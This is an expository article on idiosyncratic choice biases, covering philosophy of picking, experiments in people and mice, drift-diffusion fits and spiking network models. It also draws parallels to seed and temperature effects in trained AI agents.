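# Whether unexplained choice preferences in brains and trained agents are inevitable

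## What is an unexplained preference, and what would it mean to call it noise?

An idiosyncratic choice bias is an individual's consistent tendency to favour one of two options for no identified reason, while other individuals favour the other. Psychologists have described such tendencies for more than half a century. In *Idiosyncratic choice bias in decision tasks naturally emerges from neuronal network dynamics*, Lebovich, Darshan and colleagues (2018) tested people's eyesight by showing them a vertical line with a short bar across it and asking whether the bar was above or below the line's midpoint. On 20 of the trials, unknown to the participants, the bar crossed the line exactly at its midpoint. One person answered "up" on 18 of these trials, and another answered "up" on only one.

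An impossible trial is one like these, in which the two options are objectively equal and neither answer is correct. An individual's bias is the share of impossible trials on which they choose one option minus the share on which they choose the other. The first person's bias is 0.90 − 0.10 = +0.80, and the second's is 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90. Zero means no bias, and +1 or −1 means the same answer every time. A third participant answered "up" 11 times, a bias of +0.10, which a fair coin would easily produce. But a fair coin gives 18 or more heads in 20 tosses only about twice in ten thousand attempts, so luck is a poor explanation for the first person's bias.

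A shared bias, by contrast, is a tendency that most individuals have in the same direction. When the line is horizontal, people as a group err towards one side, so Lebovich and colleagues measured individual biases on vertical lines only. A shared bias shows up in the group average, whereas idiosyncratic biases can average to zero even when almost everyone in the group is biased. An idiosyncratic bias also differs from inconsistency between trials, since the first person still answered "down" twice. *Isomorphic decisional biases across perceptual tasks* describes choice biases as tendencies with low variability between trials and "no apparent goal or function".

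Philosophers were the first to ask whether such a person *prefers* "up". The theologian al-Ghazali (1058–1111), whose argument Averroes quotes and answers in *Tahafut al Tahafut (The Incoherence of the Incoherence)*, imagined a hungry man who can take only one of two equal dates. Al-Ghazali argued that the man would surely take one, so the will must be able to distinguish between like things. Averroes replied that the man prefers a date to no date but has no preference between the two. In 1977 Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser gave this distinction its modern names, choosing and picking. People choose when differences in their preferences determine what they take, and pick when their preferences are symmetrical, according to the definition Cass Sunstein quotes from them in *Picking vs. Choosing*. Ullmann-Margalit added in *Opting* that picking need not be trivial, because the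 stakes may be high even when the reasons are symmetrical.

Picking explains how the participant manages to answer at all, but not the result of 18 out of 20. The philosophers whom al-Ghazali opposed would have looked for a reason, "hidden or known". The dispute continues, and Champagne (2015) objects in *Don't Be an Ass* that adding a hidden cause turns picking back into choosing. But a habit need not reflect a liking. A reviewer of Ullmann-Margalit's essays points out in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that a shopper may always take the left-hand can of soup precisely because the cans are all the same to her. "Unexplained preference" is best read as naming a regularity in behaviour, with no claim about what the individual wants.

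### Frozen noise and fast noise

Lebovich and colleagues trace the bias to two kinds of randomness that differ in how long they last. Fast noise changes on every trial. In a brain, it includes the exact timing of spikes, the electrical pulses neurons use to signal. Frozen noise consists of random differences in an individual's structure that stay the same on every trial, such as unequal firing rates between the neurons that stand for "up" and those that stand for "down".

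A batch of badly minted coins has both fixed biases and random variation. Each coin came out of the press with its own slight, unplanned bend, which no longer changes and shifts its share of heads away from half. Chance still makes the result vary from toss to toss. How strong a coin's bias looks depends on the size of the bend's effect relative to this random variation, and the neural explanation of choice bias depends on the same kind of ratio.

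### What averaging removes

To remove unwanted variation, a researcher can average over trials, presentations or individuals. In an invented example that shows how these differ, two people choose many times between two equally good pictures, A and B, shown side by side. The figures are the long-run shares of choices for A.

| | A on the left | A on the right | Average over positions |
|---|---|---|---|
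| Person 1 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Person 2 | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Average over persons | 60% | 40% | 50% |

Running more trials averages out the fast noise, which makes each cell of the table more exact but does not move any cell towards 50%. Person 1 will choose a left-hand A about 18 times in 20 trials, give or take one or two, and very close to 90% of the time in 2,000 trials.

Averaging over presentations means showing the same pair in different ways. Counterbalancing is the orderly version, in which every order or position occurs equally often. It removes the effect of position, and it would do so equally well if one person leaned left and the other right. Here both take the left-hand picture 60% of the time, a shared bias of +0.20. With that gone, Person 1 still favours A by +0.60 and Person 2 still favours B by the same amount. (On the vertical line "up" is the option and the position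 at once, so there is nothing to swap.)

Averaging over individuals cancels those two opposite preferences but not a bias that everyone shares. An experimenter who always put A on the left would find that the group chose A 60% of the time on average, and might conclude that people like A when they actually like the left. The figure comes to 50% only after averaging over both individuals and sides, and even then it doesn't describe either person's choices.

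A formula shows why no number of trials can stand in for more individuals. Let *p* be an individual's long-run share of choices for one option, in one fixed presentation, and suppose each individual completes *N* independent trials. The variance of the observed shares across individuals is then

Var(*p*) + E[*p*(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

where E stands for the average over individuals. The second term is fast noise and vanishes as *N* grows. The first is the spread of the individuals themselves, and *N* does not appear in it. If half a population has *p* = 0.8 and half has *p* = 0.2, the first term is 0.09 and the second, at 20 trials, is 0.008. A population of perfectly unbiased choosers would show a variance of 0.0125. Researchers detect idiosyncratic bias by that kind of excess.

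### The same terms for trained agents

An artificial agent here means a program that has learned through training which actions to take in different situations. Most agents contain a neural network, a very large formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step so that the agent does better on an objective, such as earning a reward for reaching a goal. The weights usually stay fixed after training. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in a given situation.

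A training run is one complete training of an agent. Two runs of the same recipe can end with different weights, because they may start from different random weights, use the data in a different order, or round numbers differently on different hardware. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator and so fixes the random choices of a run. A second run with a new seed is the closest thing an experimenter has to a second participant. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines seed noise as the standard deviation of the final scores of several models trained with the same configuration but different seeds. Data-order noise is the same quantity when only the order of the training documents changes. Because training large models repeatedly is too expensive, the paper proposes using the fluctuation among the last saved versions of a single run instead. This substitute looks doubtful for preferences,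 because neighbouring versions of one run may well prefer the same options.

Now suppose that an agent can walk round an obstacle on the left or on the right, and that both routes are equally short. This is a near-tie, a situation in which two actions have equal or almost equal value under the training objective. The reward does not decide between them, but the network must still produce a score, called a logit, for each. The preference gap *g* is the difference between the two scores. If these are the only two actions, the probability of the higher-scoring one is

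1 / (1 + e^(−*g*/*T*)),

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that divides the scores before the program draws an action at random. Take a gap of 0.1. At temperature 1 the agent goes left, say, on 52.5% of occasions, a bias of 0.05 that 20 trials would never reveal. At temperature 0.1 the share is 73%. At temperature zero the agent always takes the highest-scoring option, and the bias is 1. The weights, which are the frozen noise, are identical in all three cases; only the amount of fast noise has changed.

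In trained agents, the counterparts of trials, presentations and individuals are therefore repeated draws from one policy, different wordings or orders of the same question, and separate training runs. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) divides the variation in language models' answers in nearly this way. For each model and question, it measures the spread over 10 repeated draws with one prompt and the spread over 30 wordings at temperature zero. For each question, it also measures the spread between different models' average answers. The match is imperfect because the paper's "individuals" are different models, whereas a strict parallel would need reruns of one training recipe, and its "seeds" control the sampling of answers, not training. The paper calls the spread between models "cultural signal", though another investigator might average the same kind of variation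 away.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) comes closer to the strict parallel. The experimenters repeated one training recipe and changed only the seed, which set some of the starting weights and the order of the data. They ran every model at temperature zero, so any spread in the scores had to come from training. The spread was roughly twice the ±3.4 percentage points of sampling error expected on a 1,000-question test. This shows that reruns differ, but because the questions had right answers, it doesn't show how reruns behave at a near-tie.

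A longer test does not solve the problem. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), the variance from noise drawn independently for each question is inversely proportional to the number of questions. This does not hold for noise from training seeds, because a single seed affects all of a model's answers together.

### Nuisance or product

Most experimenters have treated idiosyncratic bias as a nuisance, with good reason. Someone who studies eyesight, for example, wants to know how small a displacement a person can see. A common model gives the probability of answering "up" as 1 / (1 + e^(−(*kx* + *b*))), where *x* is the displacement, *k* is the person's sensitivity and *b* is the bias. If the model leaves out *b*, a sharp-eyed person with a strong bias will appear to see badly. In experiments on learning from reward, as Lebovich and colleagues note, the bias masks the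 learning. So researchers fit *b* for each participant without studying it further, or counterbalance the design. They usually guess that *b* comes from the participant's own history, which nobody recorded. These methods don't require *b* to be small or short-lived.

Lebovich and colleagues argue instead that *b* arises from the way brains choose. In their view, random differences in the fine structure of competing groups of neurons would produce it even if the task were perfectly symmetrical and the participant had no relevant past experience. Lebovich later wrote in *Rooted in Choice* that these biases are "often dismissed as noise" but carry a valuable signal about individuality, while conceding that long-term learning may influence them.

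The historical and neural accounts can use the same equation and fit the same *b*, but they differ on what would happen if every asymmetry were removed from the task and from the participant's past. The bias would disappear under the historical account and remain under the neural one. Lebovich and colleagues acknowledge that completely symmetrical tasks exist only in thought experiments, since two answers must differ somehow for anyone to tell which one the participant gave. The case for their view therefore has to rest on models and indirect evidence.

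"Noise" is an unhelpful word in this dispute because it can mean three different things. It can mean measurement error, which shrinks with more trials, and a stable idiosyncratic bias is not noise in that sense. It can mean a quantity the researcher did not want, in which case whether the bias is noise depends on the researcher. It can also mean something random in origin, but the people most convinced that the bias arises randomly are the ones who object to dismissing it.

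### Three meanings of "inevitable"

Lebovich and colleagues call the bias "virtually inevitable" in any comparison or decision task. If this means only that every individual has some bias, it is nearly trivial, because an exact balance between two groups of neurons, or between two computed scores, would be a remarkable coincidence. Such a bias could also be too small to detect or to matter, as may be true of the participant who answered "up" 11 times.

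A more substantial claim about populations is that individuals built to the same plan will have preferences on both sides of zero, spread more widely than fast noise alone would produce. This can be true even if many individuals have preferences near zero, and it is the claim that a model of randomly wired networks can support.

Lebovich and colleagues reject the strongest reading, that no design can suppress the bias. They expect the bias unless something actively suppresses it, such as a reward schedule that penalises it. In an artificial agent, a programmer can suppress it more simply by adding a rule that tosses a fair coin whenever two scores lie within a small margin of each other. The agent will then have no bias at those near-ties, whatever its weights.

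## How strong are these biases in people and animals?

Lebovich and colleagues gave the line test online to 100 adults in the United States. Like the person who answered "up" on 18 of the 20 impossible trials, 48 of them had a significant bias, 24 towards "up" and 24 towards "down". Across the whole group, 50.5% of the answers were "up", so there was no sign of a shared bias.

The figure of 48% depends on the length of the test. With 20 trials, a person counts as significantly biased only if they give the same answer at least 15 times. An unbiased person would do this about 4% of the time, so luck explains little of the 48%. But the test also misses many biased people, since someone who tends to answer "up" 70% of the time would reach 15 in fewer than half of such tests. The spread of the biases is more informative. Their standard deviation was 0.55 on a scale from −1 to +1, whereas luck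 alone would produce about 0.22 among unbiased people. After subtracting the variance due to trial-to-trial noise, the standard deviation is still about 0.52, so most of the spread comes from differences between people.

The bias was much smaller on the other trials, where the bar sat 5 to 10 pixels from the midpoint of a 200-pixel line and participants answered 96% correctly. Their average bias, ignoring its direction, was 0.056 on these trials and 0.46 on the impossible ones. (Twenty tosses of a fair coin would give 0.18 on average.) Someone who is nearly always right has little room to show a bias, but the two measures still correlated at 0.64, so people who leaned towards "up" on impossible trials tended to lean the same way on the others.

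Lebovich and colleagues never told participants whether an answer was correct, and showed them their accumulated bonus only every 30 trials, so that they wouldn't learn from feedback that one answer paid better. To keep participants from repeating their last "up" or "down" answer, they also put three trials with a horizontal line before every impossible vertical one. This seems to have worked, because participants repeated their previous answer on an impossible trial only 50% of the time. Everyone saw the trials in the same order, so any effect of that order should have biased participants in the same direction instead of splitting the group evenly.

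### Dragging two dots

These precautions don't rule out a quirk of eyesight that might make the upper half of the line look slightly longer to one person and slightly shorter to another. In their second experiment, Lebovich and colleagues gave participants nothing to judge. Twenty right-handed people saw two coloured dots at equal distances from a black disc and had to drag both into the disc as fast as they could. They believed that the experiment was about speed, but the experimenters wanted to know which dot they took first. Neither order was correct, so every trial was an impossible trial. A forced pause of 1.1 seconds between the drags made each a separate movement. There were ten pairs of dots, with different colours and positions, and each pair appeared 20 times.

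The experimenters calculated a separate bias for each participant on each pair. For the pair Lebovich and colleagues describe in detail, 13 of the 20 participants (65%) had a significant bias, seven clockwise and six counterclockwise. Across all ten pairs, participants took the clockwise dot first 49% of the time, so again there was no detectable shared bias. The individual biases were stronger than in the line task, with a standard deviation of 0.70, and they clustered towards the two extremes.

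That comparison needs care because the two tasks differed in much more than whether there was a right answer. The dot experiment was done in a laboratory with a fifth as many people, each of whom contributed ten biases. The same pairs also appeared repeatedly. A participant who settled on an order the first time a pair appeared, and then stuck to it, would show the same strong bias as someone with a lasting inclination. Lebovich and colleagues compared the first and second halves of both experiments and found a significant change in 17 of 300 cases, about as many as expected by chance. The biases were therefore steady within a session, but a quickly formed habit would be steady too. The experimenters also could not rule out physical differences, such as arm length, as a cause, although they kept the chair, screen and mouse pad in the same place for everyone.

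### A head start or a steady push

The drift-diffusion model describes a decision as a noisy walk between two thresholds. A running total *x* starts somewhere between 0, the threshold for "down", and *a*, the threshold for "up". At every moment it moves according to

d*x*/d*t* = *A* + *ξ*,

where *A* is a constant drift and *ξ* is fast noise. The person answers when *x* reaches a threshold, and the length of the walk determines how long the decision takes. On an easy trial, the stimulus supplies the drift. On an impossible trial an unbiased person would have no drift and would start halfway, and the noise alone would decide.

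A bias can enter this model in two ways. The walk may start off-centre, at a fraction *z* of the distance from 0 to *a*. Without drift, the probability of "up" is then *z*, so the walk would have to start nine-tenths of the way to *a* for a person to answer "up" 90% of the time. Or the walk may start in the middle but drift towards one threshold. The probability of "up" is then 1 / (1 + e^(−*Aa*)), which reaches 90% when *Aa* is about 2.2. A small drift can therefore have a large effect if the thresholds are far apart, because it has longer to add up.

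Either mechanism can produce any share of "up" answers, so telling them apart requires response times as well as choices, as Urai, de Gee and colleagues (2019) explain in *Choice history biases subsequent evidence accumulation*. An off-centre start works like a head start in a race. It produces many quick answers on the favoured side, but noise largely wipes out the advantage before slow answers are made. A drift pushes throughout the decision, so it biases slow answers as well.

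Lebovich and colleagues fitted four versions of the model to the choices and response times on impossible trials: one with no bias, one with individual starting points, one with individual drifts, and one with both. They scored each version on its fit, with a penalty for complexity. In both tasks, individual drifts improved the fit far more than individual starting points did. The version with both scored slightly better than the version with drifts alone in the line task, but better for only half of the pairs in the dot task.

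They then used the version with both to predict each person's share of "up" or clockwise choices, keeping only part of the fitted bias. The table gives the slope of the predicted shares against the observed ones. A slope of 1 means the predictions follow the differences between people, and a slope of 0 means they do not follow them at all.

| Part of the fitted bias kept | Line task | Dot task |
|---|---|---|
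| Drift and starting point | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Drift only, with a central start | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Starting point only, with no drift | 0.04 | −0.01 |

In the line task, participants' slow answers were less biased than their fast ones, and the decline was more than four times as steep as the fitted model predicted. Lebovich and colleagues suggest that this discrepancy arises because groups of neurons inhibit each other. This inhibition gives early evidence extra weight in the more detailed of their two network models, but not in the simpler one. They found no such discrepancy in the dot task.

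### What a lopsided drift leaves open

Several different causes can change the drift parameter. The fits are evidence against the simple explanation that people start each trial expecting one answer to be more common or better paid. In earlier research, such expectations mostly shifted the starting point, though not always. But according to *Persistent activity in human parietal cortex mediates perceptual choice repetition bias*, a drift bias affects a decision "just like a bias in the physical stimulus", so a person who sees the line as slightly off-centre would also show a drift bias.

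A person's own recent choices can also change the drift. Urai and colleagues analysed six experiments in which people judged motion, contrast or sounds. Some participants tended to repeat their last answer, while others tended to switch. These tendencies were associated with a change in drift that depended on the previous choice, and hardly at all with a change in starting point. The same held after wrong answers, and in experiments that gave no feedback on individual trials. *Catecholamines reduce choice history biases in perceptual decision making* replicated the result and found that a drug, atomoxetine, reduced the effect on drift but not on starting point. A drift bias can therefore come from something that changes from trial to trial and responds to brain chemistry. The fits are compatible with frozen noise, but also with other explanations.

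Another experiment tried to separate bias in seeing from bias in deciding. In *Isomorphic decisional biases across perceptual tasks*, 47 people judged whether a striped patch was tilted clockwise or counterclockwise from a mark they had to imagine at the top or bottom of the screen. A decisional bias shifts a person's answers in the same direction wherever the mark is, while a bias in seeing has a different effect for each position. The same people also made free choices between left and right, with nothing to gain from either. Their preference for one side in these choices was more closely related to their decisional bias than to their bias in seeing. This is only moderate support for the idea that some of the bias arises in choosing itself, because the analysis related 42 measures from one task to five from the other.

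### Does an individual keep the same side?

If frozen noise causes the bias, the bias should still be there on another day. Treviño, Medina-Coss y León and Haro (2020), in *Adaptive Choice Biases in Mice and Humans*, tested this with a free choice that followed a task with a right answer. Mice swam towards a picture in one arm of a pool, where they could escape equally well by a hidden platform on the left or one on the right. People used a joystick to pick out a matching picture, then pushed the stick up and left or up and right to continue. Individuals differed in which side they preferred and how strongly.

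When the experimenters retested 25 mice after 146 days, the earlier scores accounted for 96% of the variance in the later ones. For 14 people tested on different days, the figure was 45%. However, the score adds the frequency of all-left runs to that of all-right runs, so a mouse that went left every time in the first test and right every time in the second would get the same score twice. The result therefore shows that some individuals remain more one-sided than others, but not whether they keep favoring the same side. *Isomorphic decisional biases across perceptual tasks* used the same score and found no significant average change between two consecutive days. This is even weaker evidence of stability, because the average can stay the same while individual scores change.

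Treviño and colleagues also tried to train the preference away. For two days they rewarded eight mice for choosing their less preferred side, and the animals' earlier behaviour no longer predicted their choices. Once both sides gave equal rewards again, the mice soon went most of the way back to their old pattern.

In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020), mice chose between water and sugar water by licking a spout on the left or the right. Two smells indicated which drink was on which side, and the strength of each smell indicated the amount. The drinks changed sides unpredictably, so the experimenters could measure how much position affected an animal's willingness to trade one drink for the other. In one session, it took nearly four times as much water to match the appeal of the same amount of sugar water when the sugar water was on the left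 as when it was on the right.

Across 335 sessions with 19 mice, the direction of this side bias varied between sessions and between animals. Only seven mice consistently preferred one side, four the right and three the left. Kuwabara and colleagues call the bias modest and report an average of 0.08, on a scale where the session just described scores −0.66. But that average measures only the bias the mice shared, and an individual mouse could have had a much stronger one.

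The two mouse studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because a mouse that switched sides between sessions would count as stable in the first study and unstable in the second. Position could also influence choices more in the pool, where the platforms were equally good, than in the drink study, where most choices had a better option and the side mattered only as far as it could shift the comparison. When Kuwabara and colleagues silenced the lateral orbital area, a part of the frontal cortex that the mice needed for comparing the drinks, side biases became more extreme in five of seven animals. Treviño and colleagues found a similar pattern without manipulating the brain. Both mice and people became less one-sided as the pictures became easier to tell apart when the correct side depended on the picture, but the difficulty of the pictures made no difference when both sides were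 equally good. A weak residual bias is also harder to measure, so some of the apparent switching between drink sessions may be estimation error.

Some of this variation may be real, however. In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, mice learning a visual task showed early side biases that probably came from both an initial inclination and chance differences in how often each side had been rewarded. The most one-sided animals reversed their bias as they learned. *Psychedelics shift decision strategies and reconfigure orbitofrontal dynamics* describes mice moving between distinct decision-making states, which might also change how strongly a side preference affects their choices on a given day. A slightly misplaced spout could favour one side for a single session. In people, *Rooted in Choice* reports biases that lasted for months. A direct test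 in mice would offer the same drink in the same amount on both sides over many sessions, and record the direction and strength of each animal's bias.

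## Why would two evenly matched groups of neurons favour one side?

The drift-diffusion fits attribute most of a person's bias to a steady push towards one answer, but they don't explain where the push comes from when nothing on the screen favours either side. Lebovich and colleagues propose an explanation using a model simple enough to solve on paper, with one group of neurons for "up" and another for "down". The groups are the same size, and every neuron's firing rate is drawn at random from the same distribution. Although nothing in this design favours either answer, most networks built from it clearly favour one.

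The model is based on two facts about the cortex. Cortical neurons fire irregularly, so the model treats each one as a Poisson process, which has a fixed average rate but random spike times. Neurons also differ greatly in how much they fire, with many nearly silent and a few very active. Their rates roughly follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve. In the model, the rates average 2.1 spikes per second with a standard deviation of 2.7. These rates are the frozen noise, because each neuron keeps the same rate on every trial. The random timing of the spikes is the fast noise.

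During a trial, the model tracks the difference between the two groups' running spike counts. It outputs "up" as soon as the "up" group is *θ* spikes ahead, and "down" as soon as the "down" group is *θ* spikes ahead.

### Two neurons

Suppose each group has only one neuron, and chance has given the "up" neuron a rate of 3 spikes per second and the "down" neuron a rate of 2. If the first spike determines the answer, the network answers "up" on 60% of trials, because three of every five spikes come from the "up" neuron. If one neuron must instead lead the other by three spikes, the share rises to 77%.

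The second figure comes from an old problem in probability called the gambler's ruin, in which a player repeats the same unfair bet until they are a set amount ahead or behind. Here each spike is one bet. If *U* and *D* are the total firing rates of the two groups, the probability of answering "up" is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*D*/*U*)^*θ*).

The formula holds for groups of any size, because the pooled spikes of many independent Poisson neurons are also a Poisson process.

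The rates of 3 and 2 arose by chance. Another network might draw 1 and 4 and favour "down", and an exact tie is practically impossible. The unequal rates create the preference, and the irregular spikes weaken it, since the faster neuron would win every time if both fired at regular intervals.

### Two hundred thousand neurons

A bias is harder to explain in a large network, because high and low rates very nearly balance out. With 100,000 neurons in each group, the average rates of the two groups typically differ by about 0.012 spikes per second, or 0.6% of the average rate.

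But the fast noise averages out as well. Over a fifth of a second, roughly the time an unbiased network of this kind takes to decide, a single neuron's spike count is mostly random, whereas the average count of 100,000 neurons hardly varies from trial to trial. Both kinds of noise are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of neurons, so their ratio stays the same.

| Neurons in the network | Frozen difference between the groups' average rates (spikes per second) | Fast noise in that difference over one decision (spikes per second) | Ratio |
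|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| 200,000 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.85 |
| 20 million | 0.0012 | 0.0014 | 0.85 |

The figures are standard deviations, the first across networks and the second across trials. A larger network has a smaller imbalance but detects it more reliably.

Let *N* be the total number of neurons, and let *m* and *s* be the mean and standard deviation of their firing rates.

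1. The gambler's-ruin formula gives the log-odds of answering "up", ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), as *θ* ln(*U*/*D*). When the two groups are nearly equal, this is very close to 2*θ*(*U* − *D*) / (*U* + *D*).
2. The total rate *U* + *D* is close to *Nm*. The difference *U* − *D* varies from network to network. Because it is built from many independent draws, it follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *s*√*N*.
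3. Lebovich and colleagues let the threshold grow with the square root of the network's size, so that *θ* = *c*√*N*. The constant *c* is the scaled threshold.
4. After substitution, every *N* cancels. Across networks, the log-odds follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation

*S* = 2*c* × *s*/*m*.

The distribution of *p* itself follows by a change of variable:

Pr(*p*) = 1 / (*p*(1 − *p*)) × 1 / (*S*√(2π)) × exp(−[ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))]² / (2*S*²)).

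In a large network, the rate distribution matters only through the ratio of its standard deviation to its mean, so the argument holds even if the rates are not exactly log-normal.

Lebovich and colleagues used a scaled threshold of 0.65, which is a lead of about 291 spikes in a network of 200,000 neurons. The logarithms of the rates have a variance of 1, so *s*/*m* is √(*e* − 1), or 1.31, and *S* is 2 × 0.65 × 1.31, or about 1.70. A network one standard deviation from the middle therefore chooses its favoured side about 85% of the time, and about half of all networks favour one side by at least three to one.

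On a scale from −1 to +1, the biases of these networks have a standard deviation of about 0.58. For the people in the line task, it was about 0.52 after subtracting trial-to-trial noise. This agreement is weak evidence because nobody has measured *c* in a person, and a different *c* would give a different standard deviation.

The cancellation depends on the square root in the threshold. An unbiased network takes *θ*² / (*Nm*) seconds to decide on average. With *θ* = *c*√*N* this equals *c*²/*m*, about 0.2 seconds at any size. If the network grew a hundredfold while the threshold stayed at 291 spikes, decisions would be a hundred times faster, *S* would fall to 0.17, and a typical biased network would choose its favourite only 54% of the time. If the threshold also grew a hundredfold, *S* would be 17, and nearly every network would choose its favourite on every trial. By choosing the square-root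 scaling, Lebovich and colleagues in effect assume that large networks take about as long to decide as small ones. This assumption is reasonable for brains, which have to act in time.

### How equal the options have to be

In the model, moving the bar off the midpoint slightly raises the firing rates of one group and lowers those of the other. A displacement of five pixels, the smallest that participants saw on trials with a right answer, shifts the log-odds by about 3.9, more than twice the typical effect of the frozen noise. An unbiased network gets 2% of these trials wrong. A network biased one standard deviation towards "up" gets about 10% wrong when the correct answer is "down", and almost none when it is "up". At ten pixels, even the biased network is wrong on fewer than one trial in 300. The model therefore reproduces the pattern in people, whose biases were large on impossible trials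 and small on the rest.

A network with this typical bias acts as if every bar were about 2.2 pixels from where it really is. This equivalent displacement is smaller in larger networks. The effect of a real displacement on the log-odds grows with √*N*, because a displacement pushes all the neurons in a group in the same direction and doesn't average out. In a network a hundred times larger, the same bias would equal a displacement of only 0.22 pixels. So a larger network keeps its full preference between exactly equal options, but the preference decides the outcome over a narrower range of nearly equal ones.

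### A higher threshold makes the bias stronger

A network with a higher threshold needs more spikes to make a choice, so it takes longer. The frozen difference between the two groups adds up in proportion to time, while fast noise adds up only in proportion to the square root of time. A higher threshold therefore reduces the influence of fast noise but makes the choice more biased towards the side that the frozen difference favours.

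| Scaled threshold | Average time for an unbiased network | Standard deviation of the log-odds | Favoured choices by a network one standard deviation out | Networks favouring one side at least three to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.325 | 0.05 s | 0.85 | 70% | 20% |
| 0.65 | 0.2 s | 1.70 | 85% | 52% |
| 1.30 | 0.8 s | 3.41 | 97% | 75% |

The threshold changes the shape of the distribution as well as its width. When *S* is below √2, the most common bias is zero. Above √2, the distribution has two peaks, one on each side of zero, and they move outwards as the threshold rises. People's biases in the dot-dragging task also clustered towards the two extremes.

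The effect of the threshold suggests an experiment. Two people might both answer "up" on 75% of impossible trials, one because of a drift and the other because the walk begins closer to the "up" threshold. Making both people twice as cautious would move each threshold twice as far from the midpoint. The first person's odds of answering "up" would then rise from three to one to nine to one, or 90% of trials. The second person's share of "up" answers would fall to 62.5%, because the head start would cover only half as much of the distance from the midpoint to the threshold. If biases come from frozen differences in firing rates, caution should strengthen them.

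Lebovich and colleagues warn against testing this by comparing existing differences in decision time between tasks or between people. Two tasks may use different parts of the brain, with different amounts of both kinds of noise. A person may be slow because of a high threshold, which should go with a strong bias, or because of a small frozen difference, which should go with a weak one. The experimenter would need to change decision times in the same person on the same task.

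### A network that produces its own noise

In the Poisson model, the modeller adds both kinds of noise by hand, so a sceptic could object that the unequal firing rates put into the model guarantee a bias. Lebovich and colleagues therefore simulated a more realistic network in which they randomised only which neurons connect to which, without drawing firing rates at random or adding randomness to the spikes.

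This network has 32,000 excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, and 8,000 inhibitory ones, which make them less likely to. Each is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron. Its voltage rises with incoming signals and leaks back towards a resting level, and if it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. Half of the neurons respond more strongly when "up" is correct and the other half when "down" is correct. On impossible trials, all the excitatory neurons receive the same input from the stimulus, and so do all the inhibitory ones.

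Most of the connections don't depend on which answer the neurons stand for. Each neuron receives an average of 400 connections from excitatory neurons and 400 from inhibitory ones. The excitation and inhibition are both strong and nearly cancel, so a neuron fires when a brief surplus of excitation pushes it past its firing threshold, which happens at irregular moments. By chance, some neurons have slightly more favourable connections than others, so their average firing rates differ. The simulated rates are approximately log-normal, as in the cortex, even though every neuron of a given type has identical properties.

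A smaller set of connections makes the two groups compete. Each neuron receives about 20 additional inhibitory connections, all from neurons that stand for the opposite answer. In the standard version, these are three times as strong as the ordinary inhibitory connections. When the stimulus appears, both groups become more active. The group that gets ahead suppresses the other, which then inhibits it less, so the gap between them grows. The network reaches a decision when the difference between the two groups' excitatory firing rates reaches 40% of their sum.

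Lebovich and colleagues simulated 200 random wirings and gave each one 500 impossible trials. One network answered "up" 50% of the time, another 94% and a third 15%. A fair coin tossed 500 times would stray from half by about two percentage points, so luck during the trials cannot explain the second and third networks. Across all 200 networks, the biases varied far more than chance would allow. When Lebovich and colleagues fitted the drift-diffusion model to the simulated answers, differences in drift accounted for most of the bias, as in people.

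Earlier spiking models of decisions had no comparable bias in their wiring. They connected all the neurons in the competing groups to one another, weakly and symmetrically, and used outside noise to make the neurons fire irregularly. This made the models easier to analyse but removed the small structural differences that a real network would have.

### Why stronger competition means weaker bias

Lebovich and colleagues also varied the strength of the inhibition between the two groups in their simulations. Raising it from 3 to 3.4 made the networks decide faster and weakened their biases, while lowering it to 2.7 had the opposite effects.

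Stronger inhibition amplifies any lead one group has over the other, and early in a trial that lead is mostly due to chance. A group that happens to fire a few extra spikes at the start can suppress the other before the effect of the fixed difference between them has had time to accumulate. In drift-diffusion terms, weakening the inhibition acts mainly like raising the decision threshold.

A separate model supports the speed part of this explanation. *Choice selective inhibition drives stability and competition in decision circuits* (Roach, Churchland and Engel, 2023) compared circuits that differed in where their inhibitory neurons sent their output. When inhibition mainly targeted the opposing group, circuits decided faster but made more mistakes on difficult trials, and the two groups' activity sometimes diverged before the stimulus appeared. When inhibitory neurons mainly targeted their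 own group, circuits were slower and more accurate but more often failed to reach a decision. The study's trained decision-making networks depended on the arrangement of inhibition in a similar way.

Roach and colleagues were studying accuracy, not idiosyncratic bias. But a fixed difference between two groups acts much like a very faint stimulus, so a circuit that is better at detecting faint stimuli should also be more strongly influenced by its own imbalance. If so, accuracy on hard trials and bias on impossible trials could have the same source.

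### The reaction-time test

The recurrent network and the simpler model make different predictions about reaction times. Lebovich and colleagues sorted each network's impossible trials into five groups by reaction time and calculated the share of each group that agreed with the network's overall preference. In a drift-diffusion model with a central start and a constant drift, this share is the same at every speed. In the recurrent networks, it fell as answers became slower, and it fell more steeply when inhibition was stronger. A drift-diffusion model with both a drift and an off-centre start, fitted to the same simulated answers, reproduced only a fraction of the fall.

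People showed the same mismatch with the fitted model in the line task, but not in the dot task.

Differences in the strength of inhibition in the recurrent network could account for both results. Weak inhibition produces strong biases that hardly depend on speed, as in the dot task, while strong inhibition produces weaker biases that fade in slow answers, as in the line task. This is better support than the overall width of the biases, because a single quantity has to match both the strength of the biases and their dependence on speed. The match is still loose, because Lebovich and colleagues compared the direction of the effects and did not fit the network to individual participants. The tasks also differed in many ways besides any difference in inhibition. Other processes, such as a drift that varies from trial to trial or a threshold that drops over time, can also make slow answers less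 consistent.

### What the argument needs

Lebovich and colleagues name three ingredients: neurons that fire irregularly, neurons whose average rates differ, and a competition that decides the answer. The differences in rate create the bias, and without them every network would answer "up" half the time. The competition turns a small difference in activity into a definite choice. Irregular firing keeps the bias partial, as it is in most people. Without it, each network would be completely biased and give the same answer on every trial.

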